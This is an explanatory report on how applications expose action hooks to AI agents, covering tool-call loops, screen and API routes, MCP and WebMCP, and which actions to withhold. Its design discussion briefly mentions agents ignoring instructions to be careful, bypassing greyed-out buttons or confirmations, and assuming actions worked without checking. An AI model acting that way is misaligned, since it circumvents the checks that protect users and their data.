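# Software that AI agents operate directly: action hooks, how they differ from screens, and what they put at risk

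## What is an action hook, and how else can an agent operate an application?

Most applications have a graphical interface of windows, buttons and menus that people use to operate them. Many also accept instructions in other ways. An application programming interface (API) is the set of calls that a piece of software accepts from other software. A travel site, for example, can use a calendar's API to add a flight without anyone opening the calendar. A command-line interface (CLI) lets users operate software by typing text commands. An action hook is a named function that a program can call to carry out one of an application's actions, such as archiving a note, without using the graphical interface.

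Until recently, most programs that called such functions had been written in advance for a fixed purpose. Now the caller may be an AI agent, a language model that runs in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again until it judges the task done. *The Web Is Growing a Second Interface* (Salkever, 2026) describes agents that steer a browser through pages meant for "eyes and fingers" and fail when a button moves or a label changes. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should therefore design software for agents as users in their own right, and keep screens mainly for supervision, debugging and exceptions. It is a position paper without experiments, but the mismatch between agents and screens is easy to see when following an agent through a task.

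### The agent loop and the tool call

A language model by itself only produces output. It cannot open a file or press a button. An ordinary program runs around it and does have those powers, and the two work together by means of tool calls. A tool call is a structured message in which the model names a function and supplies its arguments, for the surrounding program to execute. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the company's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, gives the cycle in roughly these steps:

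1. The program sends the model the user's request, along with a list of the functions on offer.
2. The model replies with one or more tool calls.
3. The program runs each call and collects the results.
4. The program sends the whole conversation back to the model with the results added.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model replies without a tool call, normally because it has a final answer.

The loop can also end because the model reaches a length limit or refuses to continue. Programs often cap the number of rounds. The sample code in Anthropic's *Computer use tool* stops after ten, so that a stuck agent does not run up costs indefinitely.

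A small example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* has a weather function. The developer writes a definition with a name, a one-sentence description and a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments that the function accepts and their types. This schema requires one argument, a piece of text called `location`. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model outputs a call, and the program looks up the weather and returns the result. Without the surrounding formatting, the two messages amount to this:

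```
CALL
  id:         call_01
  name:       get_weather
  arguments:  {"location": "San Francisco, CA"}

RESULT
  for call:   call_01
  content:    "15 degrees"
```

The identifier shows which call the result belongs to, since a model can output several calls at once. The model then writes an ordinary sentence for the user. When a call fails, the program returns an error message and marks the result as an error. If the model left out the location, for example, the message can name the missing argument. Claude then usually corrects the call and retries two or three times before apologising to the user, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*.

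The model sees only the definition of `get_weather` and what the program returns, not the code behind it. If the program returns "done" after a job that partly failed, the model has no reason to doubt it unless it makes another call to check.

### Other names, and other hooks

There is no settled term for these functions. Anthropic uses "tool" for anything a model can call. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) refers to agents that invoke predefined APIs. Wang and colleagues propose a stricter term, "invocable capability", for a function that is self-contained, with no reliance on the hidden state of a screen, and that behaves consistently enough when repeated for an agent to plan around it. An action hook may not meet this standard. For example, a function that archives "the selected note" is an action hook, but its effect depends on what somebody last clicked.

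The word "hook" also has older meanings in programming, which causes confusion. In React, a widely used library for building web interfaces, Hooks are functions that a programmer calls inside a component to use the library's features. One of them, `useState`, lets an image gallery keep track of which picture the visitor has selected. React Hooks are internal to the page's code, so an agent can't call them.

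Coding agents have hooks of another sort. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, hooks are shell commands that the user sets up and that Claude Code runs at fixed points in its work. A typical one runs a formatting program over every file that the agent has just edited. The formatting happens every time because it doesn't depend on the model choosing to run it. The website software WordPress already uses the exact phrase "action hook". In WordPress' *Hooks*, the phrase means a predefined spot in the software's code where a plugin developer can attach a function, which WordPress runs whenever it reaches that spot. Hooks in both WordPress and Claude Code respond to events, whereas an action hook in this report's sense runs only when a program or an agent calls it by name.

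### One task by four routes

Suppose a hypothetical notes application runs in a browser and holds a few hundred notes. Clicking a tag in the list on the left side of the window filters the notes, and an Archive button takes the selected notes out of the main list without deleting them. The user tells an agent to archive every note tagged 2025, and there are twelve of them.

An agent uses tool calls whichever route it takes, which can make the routes hard to tell apart. They differ in what the called function does. A function called `left_click` operates a mouse and works the same way in a notes application as in a spreadsheet, so it is not an action hook. A function called `archive_notes` is one, because it is an action of the notes application itself.

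On the first route, the agent works from pictures of the screen. Anthropic's computer use tool gives Claude 17 functions for this, including `screenshot`, `left_click`, `scroll` and `type`. The agent requests a screenshot, finds the tag 2025 in it, and sends a click with a pair of coordinates, say [84, 310], counted in pixels from the top left corner. The program performs the click and returns a short acknowledgment such as "OK". This doesn't show whether the notes application responded, so the agent needs a second screenshot to see whether the list now shows only the notes from 2025. It can then click the first note, scroll down, Shift-click the last one to select the whole range, click Archive, and take another screenshot.

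If the program shrinks its screenshots to save space, it must scale the coordinates back up, or the clicks will land in the wrong place. Small labels may be illegible, so the tool has a `zoom` function that returns part of the screen at full resolution. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and check the result after each step. To reduce the number of rounds, Claude can send several actions together, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The program should run them in order and stop at the first failure, because each action usually depends on the one before.

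A browser can also supply a page as text, which is the basis of the second route. Browsers maintain an accessibility tree, a structured description of the elements on a page with their roles and labels, which exists chiefly so that screen readers can describe pages to blind users. With the functions in Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, an agent can request this tree and get back lines like these:

```
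link "2024" [ref_3]
link "2025" [ref_4]
button "Archive" [ref_9]
```

The agent now sends a click on `ref_4`, with no coordinates. The program keeps a record of which element each reference stands for, so it clicks the element recorded for `ref_4` and returns a line such as "Clicked element ref_4". The agent reads the page again, finds a checkbox beside each note, ticks the boxes by their references and clicks Archive. Playwright, a browser automation tool, works the same way. In the example in its *Interaction* documentation, a snapshot of the page labels a Submit button `e12`, and the agent clicks `e12`.

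A reference still works when the layout shifts and the button moves, whereas a coordinate would miss. But references expire when the page changes substantially, and the agent must then read the page again. By default the browser tool returns only the visible elements, so an agent that wants every note tagged 2025 has to scroll or ask for the elements outside the window too. Some content, such as a drawing canvas or a remote desktop inside the page, often has no useful entry in the tree, so the agent goes back to screenshots and coordinates. Whether it uses references or coordinates, the agent is still operating the graphical interface through controls designed for people.

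The third route uses a command-line interface instead of the graphical one, if the notes application has one. The agent can send a line of text to a shell, the program that reads typed commands and runs them. It might first send `notes list --tag 2025` and get back the numbers and titles of twelve notes. It can then archive them one at a time, starting with `notes archive 118`, or write a short loop that archives all twelve in a single command. In the setup that Anthropic's *Bash tool* describes, the surrounding program keeps one shell session open, runs each command in it, and returns the output and any error messages together as text. The session cannot handle a command that waits for typed input, so if `notes archive` prompts "Are you sure?", the agent receives nothing until a time limit expires.

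The notes application Obsidian offers this route through a command line, which requires version 1.12 of the Obsidian installer. Obsidian's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company was still adding commands and changing their parameters in February 2026. One command lists the files with a given tag, and another moves a file to a different folder, so an agent can do the archiving job by moving each note into a folder for old notes. A more general command, `command`, runs any command registered in the application, including those that plugins have added, when given its identifier.

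A command like `notes archive` is already close to an action hook, since it has a name and bypasses the screen. The remaining difference is one of form. A shell accepts any string, and the agent must know the right syntax from the help text or from its training. On the fourth route the application supplies a definition that spells out what the function does and what arguments it accepts, often through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard by which applications list their hooks to agents. For the notes application, the definition could be as short as this:

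```
{
  "name": "archive_notes",
  "description": "Archive all notes that carry a given tag.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "tag": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["tag"]
  }
}
```

Here the agent sees only this definition and the user's request, not an image or a page. It calls `archive_notes` once, with the arguments `{"tag": "2025"}`. The surrounding program passes the call to the application, which archives the notes and returns a result such as `{"archived": 12}`. The agent then tells the user that it has archived twelve notes. It cannot say which twelve, because the developer chose to return only a count, not titles. Another developer might have split the job into two hooks, one to find notes by tag and one to archive a single note. The agent would then have made thirteen calls and seen the titles before archiving anything.

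Zhang and colleagues draw the same contrast with a calendar. To schedule an hour's meeting, an agent with access to the calendar's API makes a single call with the details, while an agent that works on the screen opens the web page, finds the right day, fills in the fields and clicks to save. They also point out that an agent that calls functions can do only what developers have chosen to expose. If nobody has written a hook for archiving, for example, the agent can't archive anything with a function call, whereas an agent that works on the screen can try any control it can see.

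An agent may have access to both action hooks and the screen. In Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product for delegating tasks to Claude, the agent can use the screen when it has no connector or tool for a task. With the user's permission, it can then open applications, click and type on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*.

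## How can an application expose every user action?

Long before language models existed, programmers looked for ways to let scripts perform an application's actions, because users wanted to automate tasks they were doing by hand. Some of the solutions closely resemble what developers now recommend for agents.

### Emacs, AppleScript and Blender

Each command in the text editor Emacs has a name, such as `next-line`, and keys get their meaning from a table that links them to these names, as the GNU Project's *Keys and Commands* explains. Programs can call the same commands. Stallman (1981), who created the editor, designed its functions to take any text they need from the calling program, or to prompt for it if a person pressed the key. But he pointed out that programs do not always need the same editing operations as people. Developers can mark commands that make sense only at the keyboard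 as interactive-only, and programmers who call them from code then get a warning, according to the GNU Project's *Defining Commands*.

Apple brought scripting to graphical applications in the early 1990s. Scripts in its AppleScript language send applications messages called Apple events, and a "scriptable" application carries them out. A "recordable" application also sends itself an Apple event for each significant user action, so the system can record these actions as a script. For example, when the user chooses New from the File menu, the application sends itself a Create Element event, and the code that handles that event creates the document. Apple's *Recordable Applications* advised developers to separate the interface from the code that does the work in this way throughout the application.

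*AppleScript*, a 2007 history of the project by William Cook, who led the language's design, reports that public lists in 2006 contained 160 scriptable applications but only 25 recordable ones. Even typing was hard to record. If the interface passed on each letter at once, recording the word "Hello" produced five commands, but if it waited for the whole word, the user couldn't see the text appear.

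Blender, a 3D graphics program, has around 2,000 named operators. According to Blender's *Operators*, buttons and shortcuts usually call an operator, scripts can call the same one, and the operator system can save an undo state after each success. The weakness is that operators act on whatever the user has selected or has in view. Blender's *Using Operators* explains that a Python script can't pass an operator the object to work on, and that the call returns only whether the operator finished. If the wrong part of the window is active, the call may fail with the message "context is incorrect", which doesn't specify the correct context.

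### One definition for the button and the agent

Several companies now promote a design for agents in which a developer defines each action once, and both the button and the agent call it. WordPress calls these actions "abilities". *From Abilities to AI Agents* (WordPress, 2026) lists an ability's main parts as a name, schemas for the input and output, a permission check, and a handler, which is the function that performs the action. An example ability from WordPress (2025) counts a site's published posts. It accepts a post type, returns a whole number, and runs only for users with permission to read.

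For the hypothetical notes application, a definition for archiving one note could look like this:

```
define action
  name:         archive_note
  description:  "Archive one note. The user can restore it later."
  arguments:    note_id (text, required)
  permission:   the signed-in user may edit this note
  handler:      find the note
                if it is locked, stop and return an error
                cancel its reminders
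                set archived to true and save
                return its note_id and title
```

Suppose the user selects a note titled "Lisbon trip" and clicks Archive. The code behind the button looks up the selected note's identifier, 118, and calls `archive_note` with the arguments `{"note_id": "118"}`. The application checks the arguments against the schema, checks the signed-in user's permissions, and then runs the handler. The handler cancels the reminders, archives the note, and returns its identifier and title. The button's code uses this result to remove the note from the list and show a short confirmation.

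Suppose the user instead types "archive my Lisbon note" to an agent. The agent has no highlighted row, so it first calls a search hook, which returns the identifier 118. It then outputs a call to `archive_note` with the same arguments the button used. The surrounding program passes the call to the application, along with a credential that shows which user the agent is working for. The application checks the call against the same schema, then runs the same permission check and handler. This time the result goes back to the model as text, so the application must also update the window, or the user will still see the note in the list.

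Builder.io, which makes software development tools, has a framework in which developers define each action once. *Agent-Native* (Gopinath, 2026), the company's introduction to the idea, describes an action called `reply-to-email`, which consists of a description, a schema and a function to run. From this definition, the framework can produce a function for the interface, a tool for the agent, a web address that other programs can call, a command for the command line and a tool for outside agents over MCP. To keep the interface up to date, the framework changes a version number whenever an action writes to the database. The interface checks that number regularly and reloads the affected data.

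The design only works if the rules are part of the action. If a developer only greys out the Archive button for locked notes, people can't archive them, but an agent still can because it calls the action without using the button. An agent also bypasses a confirmation dialog that belongs to the button. Every's *How to Build Agent-native* (2026), which draws on four applications that the media and software company is building, similarly concludes that a model may ignore an instruction to be careful, so the safeguard for an irreversible action such as deleting files has to be in the tool itself.

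In Blender, each operator can have its own test of whether it can currently run. If the test fails, the interface disables the operator's button, and a script that calls the operator gets an error. The developer can also add a reason for the refusal, which appears in the error message and when the user points at the disabled button. Blender's developers acknowledge that few operators give a reason so far. An agent could use the reason to work out what to fix before trying again.

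### How separate copies drift apart

Many applications implement the same action several times. Gopinath describes a team that builds the button first, then an API, then a connection for automation services, a tool definition for a language model and a command for the command line, each of which may be separate code.

In the notes application, the archive button's code might also cancel the note's reminders, while the API, which another team wrote for the phone version, only sets `archived` to true. Users who archive notes on their phones then keep getting reminders about them. The developer of the agent's tool copies the API code, including this fault. Later, the company introduces shared notebooks, in which only the owner may archive notes. Someone adds this rule to the button and the API but forgets the tool, so a guest who can't archive a note by clicking can have an agent do it.

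Cross (2026) argues in *Your App Is Your Agent* that a team that adds an agent to a finished product ends up building every capability twice and then has to keep the two versions consistent. She says a shared set of actions keeps them "locked together". This is plausible, but neither she nor Gopinath measures how much the versions drift apart or how much work the shared design saves, and both work for Builder.io, which is promoting the framework.

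The claim also holds only if the interface has no other way to reach the working code, a condition Cook's team set for recordable applications. If a developer writes a button that changes the database directly, the agent can't perform that action, and the framework may give no warning. A team can guard against this with an automatic check that rejects interface code containing direct database writes.

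When several routes share one definition of an action, both mistakes and corrections in it affect all of them. If a developer forgets the permission check, for example, it is missing from every route. Gopinath's short email example contains no permission check of its own, although he insists elsewhere that an agent must not reach records that its user can't. WordPress' developers reduced the risk of forgetting the check by requiring one in each ability, as the list of changes in WordPress' *Abilities API* shows.

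### Parity between the agent and the user

The single definition is a way of building actions. It doesn't settle how many actions to build. The usual answer among those who promote agent-native software is parity. Shipper and Claude, in *Agent-native Architectures*, a guide that Every's Dan Shipper wrote with Anthropic's model, state the principle that whatever a user can do through the interface, "the agent should be able to achieve through tools". They call it the foundation of their other principles. To apply it, a developer draws up a capability map, which lists the user's actions and a way for the agent to achieve each of them. Their example happens to be a notes application:

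| User action | How the agent can achieve it |
|---|---|
| Create a note | Write a file to the notes folder, or call `create_note` |
| Tag a note as urgent | Update the file's metadata, or call `tag_note` |
| Search notes | Call `search_files` or `search_notes` |
| Delete a note | Call `delete_file` or `delete_note` |

The map lists outcomes, and Shipper and Claude stress that tools need not match buttons one to one. Much of a graphical interface exists to help a person see and point. An agent doesn't need hooks for the scrolling and Shift-clicking used to select twelve notes, for example, because it can pass the twelve identifiers directly. One button might also create a note from a template, add it to a notebook and share it with a team, while an agent could reach the same result with three calls. Parity requires only that the agent can achieve the same outcome, so whether to offer one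 large hook or several small ones is a separate design question.

Shipper and Claude also suggest checking whether the agent can create, read, update and delete every kind of item in the application. They find that developers often write `create_note` and `read_notes` but forget the actions for updating and deleting notes. The agent then can't fix a typo in a user's meeting notes, which the user could do by hand in a few seconds.

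Parity requires some hooks that read or control the screen without changing the user's data. A user may say "open the Lisbon note" or "rewrite this paragraph", and for the second request the agent needs to know which paragraph the user has highlighted. Cook noted the same demand in the 1990s, when users wanted scripts to control an application's windows as well as its data. Builder.io's framework therefore has a `view-screen` action, which returns a snapshot of what the user is looking at, and a `navigate` action, which opens a particular record or page.

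The two companies also disagree about whether to limit an agent to the application's own actions, which matters for safety. In Builder.io's design, the agent works through those actions. Shipper and Claude prefer to start with general tools for reading and writing files, add specific ones such as `create_note` later, and normally keep the general ones available. They think an agent that can only call existing features won't be able to do things the developer never thought of. But in the notes application, an agent that edits a note's file can set `archived` to true without calling `archive_note`, and so skip the test for locked notes and leave the reminders running. Shipper and Claude do allow developers to restrict the general tools for security or data integrity. In an application with rules like these, that exception would apply to most of the user's data.

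### Actions that an application may withhold

Taken literally, parity would give an agent hooks for closing the user's account, paying invoices and deciding who can see which notes. Shipper and Claude mostly accept this, and they recommend requiring approval for destructive actions instead of removing them. Gopinath likewise wants the agent to face the same confirmations as the user, for instance before changing a billing setting. Shipper and Claude criticise developers who restrict agents because of "vague safety concerns rather than specific risks", but a few actions do carry specific risks.

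Closing an account can delete the user's notes, the archive, the earlier versions and the login needed to ask for any of it back. Most people do this once, if ever. A hook would save them perhaps a minute, but a mistaken call could delete everything in the account, so there is little reason to offer a hook for this action.

Whether to let agents make payments is harder to decide. An application can't undo a payment once the money is in someone else's bank account, but paying is often the whole purpose of a task in a shopping or invoicing application, and an agent that can't pay is much less useful. The developer can divide the work so that the agent fills the basket and the user presses Pay.

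Permission changes vary in risk. Sharing a note with a colleague is routine, and the user can withdraw access later, although the colleague may have copied the note by then. A hook that lets an agent widen its own access is much more dangerous, because the other permission checks depend on the limits this hook can change. A developer can offer a hook for sharing notes without offering one that lets an agent widen its own access.

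WordPress is generally more cautious than Every. Registering an ability doesn't make it available to agents. The developer must also mark it as public or list it explicitly for WordPress' *MCP Adapter*, the component that connects abilities to agents. WordPress' *Enable Abilities for MCP* describes a separate plugin that gives the site's owner a switch for each of its 53 abilities. Shipper and Claude instead recommend leaving everything open unless the developer has a reason to close it. The approaches probably differ because a personal reading application has one user and one developer, whereas a WordPress site may run plugins from many authors and hold many people's work.

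Withholding an action also has drawbacks. An agent moving a user's notes to a new account may have to stop at the last step, and the user must then notice and finish the job. The application can at least return a message that identifies the right settings page, so the agent can tell the user where to go.

Leaving out a hook also doesn't prevent an action if the agent can perform it another way. An agent that may also use the screen, as in Anthropic's Cowork, could open the settings and click Delete account. To withhold an action reliably, the developer has to protect the action itself, for instance by requiring the user's password again.

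### Adding hooks to an existing application

All of this is easiest in a new application. In an older one, the code that does the work is often mixed up with the code that runs the screen. The Archive button in an older version of the notes application might work like this:

```
when the user clicks Archive:
  if the button is grey, stop
  row  = the highlighted row in the list
  note = the note in that row
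  cancel the note's reminders
  set archived to true and save
  remove the row from the list
  show "Archived" at the bottom of the window
```

An agent has no highlighted row or button, so it can't call this code. The thorough fix is to refactor the code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does for the user. The developer creates a function that takes a `note_id` and moves into it the two lines that cancel the reminders and save the note. The function also checks whether the note is locked, which replaces the old check for a grey button. The button's code now finds the selected note, calls the function and updates the list. The developer can then add a schema and a permission check and register the function as an action.

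Blender's developers recommend much the same division. An operator should collect what it needs from the screen, call a few general functions to do the work, and then update the interface. In their experience, programmers pass the whole state of the interface into a function because it is convenient, but eventually someone needs that function where no such state exists. The programmers then have to change a series of functions or resort to workarounds.

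Refactoring can be slow. Cook found that adding scripting was usually possible if an application already kept its data separate from its presentation, and much harder otherwise. Even a well-organised application could need a new layer, because functions written for internal use may not suit outside callers. The hooks also need maintenance after they are built. When Apple moved its software to Mac OS X, released in 2001, it sometimes sacrificed scripting support, and the number of scriptable applications fell significantly. Developers have a strong incentive to keep an action working if a button and the agent both depend on it.

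Developers can start with Apple's rule for recording, which says that an application should generate an event for any action the Undo command could reverse. These reversible actions make a convenient first list of hooks and are safer to expose. The list leaves out actions such as sending and publishing, which need more thought. Developers can also, as Every suggests, let an agent experiment with the existing application in a safe space outside the live product, so that the team learns what the agent needs without putting working features at risk.

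A quicker method works for web applications. When the user clicks Archive, the page usually sends a request to an address on the company's server, such as `/notes/118/archive`. A developer can watch these requests in the browser's built-in tools and write a hook that sends the same ones, without changing the interface. A well-built server already checks permissions on every request, because requests from a browser can't be trusted.

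But the requests may not contain the whole action. If the page cancels the reminders through a second request, a hook that copies only the first will leave them running. The hook also bypasses any rule that exists only in the page's code, such as the grey button. Companies also change these internal addresses without notice, which their own developers can manage but which can break an outsider's hook. The method doesn't help with a desktop application that keeps everything on the user's computer.

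The most radical approach doesn't need hooks written in advance. *Every Software as an Agent* (Xu, 2025) proposes giving the agent the application's source code and letting it write new code for each request, which runs inside the live program. Xu tested a small prototype with five language models, all from early 2025 or before, on five tasks in a desktop music player and five in a desktop text editor. The models each completed between six and eight of the ten tasks. Xu didn't test agents that use the screen or ready-made hooks on the same tasks, so the results don't show which approach is better. Current models would probably do better with all three.

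In most of the failed tasks, the code ran without an error but didn't do what the user had asked, so the agent had no reason to try again. When the code did cause an error, the model could sometimes use the message to correct itself. Asked to turn the music up slightly, OpenAI's o3-mini looked for the volume setting in the wrong place twice and succeeded on the third attempt. None of the models showed the user's listening history at first. After several more prompts, o1 produced code that opened the music library and clicked the sixth tab, assuming this was the history. That code would break if the developers rearranged the tabs, just as a click on fixed coordinates would.

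Xu rates this approach as the most widely applicable of the three and also the least safe. Code inside the running program can reach practically all of the application's data, so a mistake could corrupt the database. In the notes application, generated code could archive a locked note or overwrite every title without calling an action that has a permission check. Xu leaves protections for future work but suggests several, including running the code in a restricted environment, inspecting it automatically before it runs, and taking a snapshot of the data to restore if something goes wrong. Xu also proposes saving successful code as a reusable function. A developer could then review the function, add the missing checks and register it as an ordinary action.

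## How does an agent find and call an application's hooks?

An agent needs a way to find and call an application's actions. The developer of the notes application could offer `archive_note` through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), through the open web page, through the operating system or as a typed command. The same handler can archive the note in each case, but the routes differ in where the code runs, whose login it uses and whether the application has to be open.

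### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024, and other AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, have since adopted it. Under the protocol, a client in the software around the model communicates with a server, which is a program that offers the hooks. The server can run on the user's computer, where the client starts it and exchanges text with it directly, or on the application company's machines, where the client reaches it over the web. Usually the user or an administrator first adds the server to the agent's settings by entering its web address or the command that starts it.

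According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview*, a server on the web should follow the protocol's authorization framework, in which the user typically signs in to the application and grants the agent an access token. A local server instead takes its credentials from its environment, such as a key the user has stored in the computer's settings.

The client begins with a `tools/list` request. The server replies with the name, description and schema of each hook, much like the definition of `archive_notes` shown earlier. The server also specifies how long the client may keep the list before asking for a new one.

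The model then chooses among these hooks in the usual agent loop, and MCP plays no part in the choice. If two hooks have similar descriptions and the model picks the wrong one, the call is still valid under the protocol.

The client turns the model's tool call into a `tools/call` request. To archive the note with the identifier 118, it would send a message like this:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
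  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "archive_note",
    "arguments": {"note_id": "118"},
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies the message format, JSON-RPC, which is older than MCP and which programs use to call functions in other programs. The `_meta` part contains the version of the protocol and the optional features that the client supports, in this case none. The server checks the arguments, runs the handler and replies under the same `id`:

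```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {"type": "text", "text": "Archived note 118, Lisbon trip"}
    ]
  }
}
```

A call can fail in two ways. If the request is faulty, for instance because the client left out the protocol version, the server returns an `error` with a numeric code and a message. If the request is fine but the note is locked, the server returns an ordinary result with the field `isError` set to true and text that explains the problem to the model.

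Sometimes the server needs more information to finish a call. For example, the agent might ask it to move a note to the notebook "Work" when the user has two notebooks with that name. The server can then return a result of type `input_required` that contains a question. The client gets the user's answer and repeats the original call with the answer included. A server can request the user's confirmation in the same way.

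### Sessions and open documents after July 2026

The messages above follow the revision of MCP dated 28 July 2026, which changed how servers keep track of work that takes several calls. Under the previous version, from November 2025, the client and server began with a handshake. A server on the web could also start a session and give the client a code to send with every later request. The server could store any data under that code, such as which document the agent had open.

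The new revision removes both the handshake and these sessions, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* records. Each request must now contain everything the server needs to process it, and the server must not infer anything from earlier requests, even if they came over the same connection. If a server needs to remember something between calls, it creates a handle, which is an identifier that the client passes back as an ordinary argument. For a spreadsheet application, the change looks like this:

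```
With a session:
  open_document(path: "budget.xlsx")
  set_cell(cell: "B4", value: 120)

With a handle:
  open_document(path: "budget.xlsx")     returns "doc_7f3"
  set_cell(document: "doc_7f3", cell: "B4", value: 120)
```

In the first version, `set_cell` changes whichever document the session has open. If an agent is doing two jobs at once and the second opens `salaries.xlsx` in the same session, the first job's next edit goes into the wrong file. With a handle, the edit goes to the budget regardless of what else the agent has opened.

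Handles also create work. The model has to copy the handle correctly into each call, and it may fail to do so in a long conversation if the surrounding program has cut earlier messages to save space. The developer has to decide how long a handle remains valid, and once it expires, the server should return an error with instructions to reopen the document. The server must also check the user's permissions on every call, since anyone who obtains a handle could otherwise use it. It can't rely on the client's name for this, because clients report their own names and the protocol doesn't verify them.

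In a desktop application, the user also has a document open, so if they say "fix the second paragraph", the agent needs to know which document they mean. The developer could provide a hook such as `get_active_document`, which returns a handle for the document in the front window, and require that handle in every editing hook. The agent's edits then go to the right document even if the user switches windows. A hook that edits "the current document" could change the wrong one after a switch. Blender's operators have the same weakness, because they act on whatever the user has selected.

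The list of hooks can no longer vary from one connection to another either. Previously, an application could wait to list its table-editing hooks until the agent opened a document with tables. Now it has to list them from the start and return an error when an agent calls one on a document without tables.

Another change is that a client can no longer resume a response interrupted by a broken web connection. It loses the response and must send the request again under a new `id`. But the server may already have carried out the first request, so a hook that adds a paragraph could add it twice. Developers of hooks that change data need to guard against this, for example by having the agent supply an identifier for the new paragraph so that the server can recognise the repeat.

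For long jobs, such as exporting a video, an official extension lets the server immediately return a handle for the job. The client then checks the job's progress with separate requests.

The revision mainly benefits companies that run a server on many machines. Any machine can answer any request, because none of them has to store information about the client between requests. Some older servers still work with newer clients, since a client can find out which versions a server supports and use an older one. But to work with those servers, the client has to keep its code for the handshake.

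### How WebMCP puts hooks in a web page

WebMCP is a proposed browser standard that lets a web page register hooks for an agent in the browser. Google and Microsoft are leading its development. Its definitions borrow their form from MCP's, but the name is misleading because the browser passes calls between the agent and the page without using MCP's messages.

A developer can register a hook in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. For the notes application, the code could be:

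```
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "archive_note",
  description: "Archive one note. The user can restore it later.",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { note_id: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["note_id"]
  },
  execute: async ({ note_id }) => {
    const note = await archiveNote(note_id);
    return `Archived "${note.title}"`;
  }
});
```

Here `archiveNote` is the function that the page's Archive button already calls. When an agent visits the page, it gets the list of registered tools from the browser, chooses one and supplies the arguments. The browser runs the `execute` function and passes the returned text to the agent. The developer can also add tool annotations, such as a label indicating that a hook only reads data.

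According to *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), Google's documentation of the JavaScript version, if a call sends the browser to a new page, the agent receives an empty result and has to look at the new page to find out what happened. The user or the agent can cancel a running call, which sends the function a signal. The function stops only if the developer has written code that responds to the signal, and any changes it has already saved remain.

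The second version of WebMCP uses the forms that many pages already contain. InfoQ (2026) gives the example of a flight search form to which the developer adds a tool name and a description. A form for creating a note could look like this:

```
<form toolname="create_note"
      tooldescription="Create a note in the open notebook">
  <label>Title <input name="title" required></label>
  <label>Text <textarea name="text"></textarea></label>
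  <button>Save</button>
</form>
```

The browser works out the schema from the form's fields, so the developer doesn't need to write any JavaScript. The agent fills in the fields, and the user can check them and click Save. If the developer adds the attribute `toolautosubmit`, the agent can submit the form itself.

Forms are much easier to add, but so far developers have mostly used JavaScript. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on WebMCP, said in August 2026 that pages in Chrome's trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and form tools about 20,000 times. His comment appears in W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public record of a review by the Technical Architecture Group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. At a meeting the day before he commented, he put form registrations at a couple of million, according to the minutes,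 so the form count is uncertain.

These figures don't measure how many developers use each version or how often agents call the tools. Every page has to register its tools anew, so one large shopping site can account for millions of registrations. Farolino's explanation for the difference is still plausible, because many actions, such as filtering a list or adding an overlay in a picture editor, don't resemble a form.

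### Why the page has to be open

A WebMCP hook runs in the page as part of its code, so it can do whatever the rest of that code can do. When `archiveNote` sends a request to the company's server, the browser attaches the user's login, as it does when the user clicks the button, so the agent doesn't need its own password or access token. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) stresses that hooks don't bypass the site's permission checks. But the agent acts with the user's full permissions, whereas a separate token could give it fewer.

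A hook that runs in the page can also read data that exists only there, such as a half-typed note the user hasn't saved or which notes are selected in the list. A server has only the data the page has sent it. The hook can update the page immediately too, so when it deletes a note, the user sees the note disappear from the list.

The page can change its hooks as the user works. For example, it might offer `archive_selected_notes` only while some notes are selected. Under the new version of MCP, a server can no longer vary its hooks this way for a single connection. Experimental packages for React and two other programming libraries add a hook when part of the page appears and remove it when that part disappears. The React package does this with a function called `useWebMCP`. React calls this kind of function a Hook, but the term is unrelated to the action hooks that `useWebMCP` registers.

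An agent can call a hook only while the page is open in a tab or a similar window. A user can't close the browser and have an agent tidy their notes overnight through WebMCP, although an MCP server on the web could do this. An agent also has to visit a page to find out whether it has any hooks. Chrome for Developers (2026) lists both limitations and adds that developers of complex sites will probably have to reorganise some of their code.

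A page embedded in another site, such as a booking form inside a hotel's website, can register hooks only if the outer page permits it. An agent that runs inside a web page, such as a shop's chat window, normally sees only hooks from its own site. Despite these limits, an agent that can operate the browser can still click the page's ordinary buttons.

### Browser support for WebMCP

WebMCP was still experimental in late 2026 and had changed several times. MCP Playground's *WebMCP in 2026* (2026) explains that the designers moved the hooks from `navigator.modelContext` to `document.modelContext` because tools belong to a document and not to the browser. Chrome deprecated the old name in version 150, although its trial continued to accept both. Two early functions, `provideContext` and `clearContext`, had already disappeared from the draft in March, so guides that use them no longer work.

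Chrome and Edge offer WebMCP through origin trials, in which a website registers with the browser's maker and receives a token that turns on an experimental feature for the site's visitors for a limited time. The Chrome team's estimated schedule in May 2026 was to run the trial from version 149 to version 156 and release the feature generally in version 157 (Chromestatus, 2026, *Intent to Experiment*). The unofficial guide *WebMCP*, which gives each browser's status as of 5 November, still listed Chrome as being in a trial.

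Microsoft's *WebMCP* gave 17 November 2026 as the end date of the Edge trial. Microsoft was still inviting websites to register in its documentation of 2 December, so it has presumably extended the trial. Developers can also turn the feature on for their own computers in Edge 159 or later.

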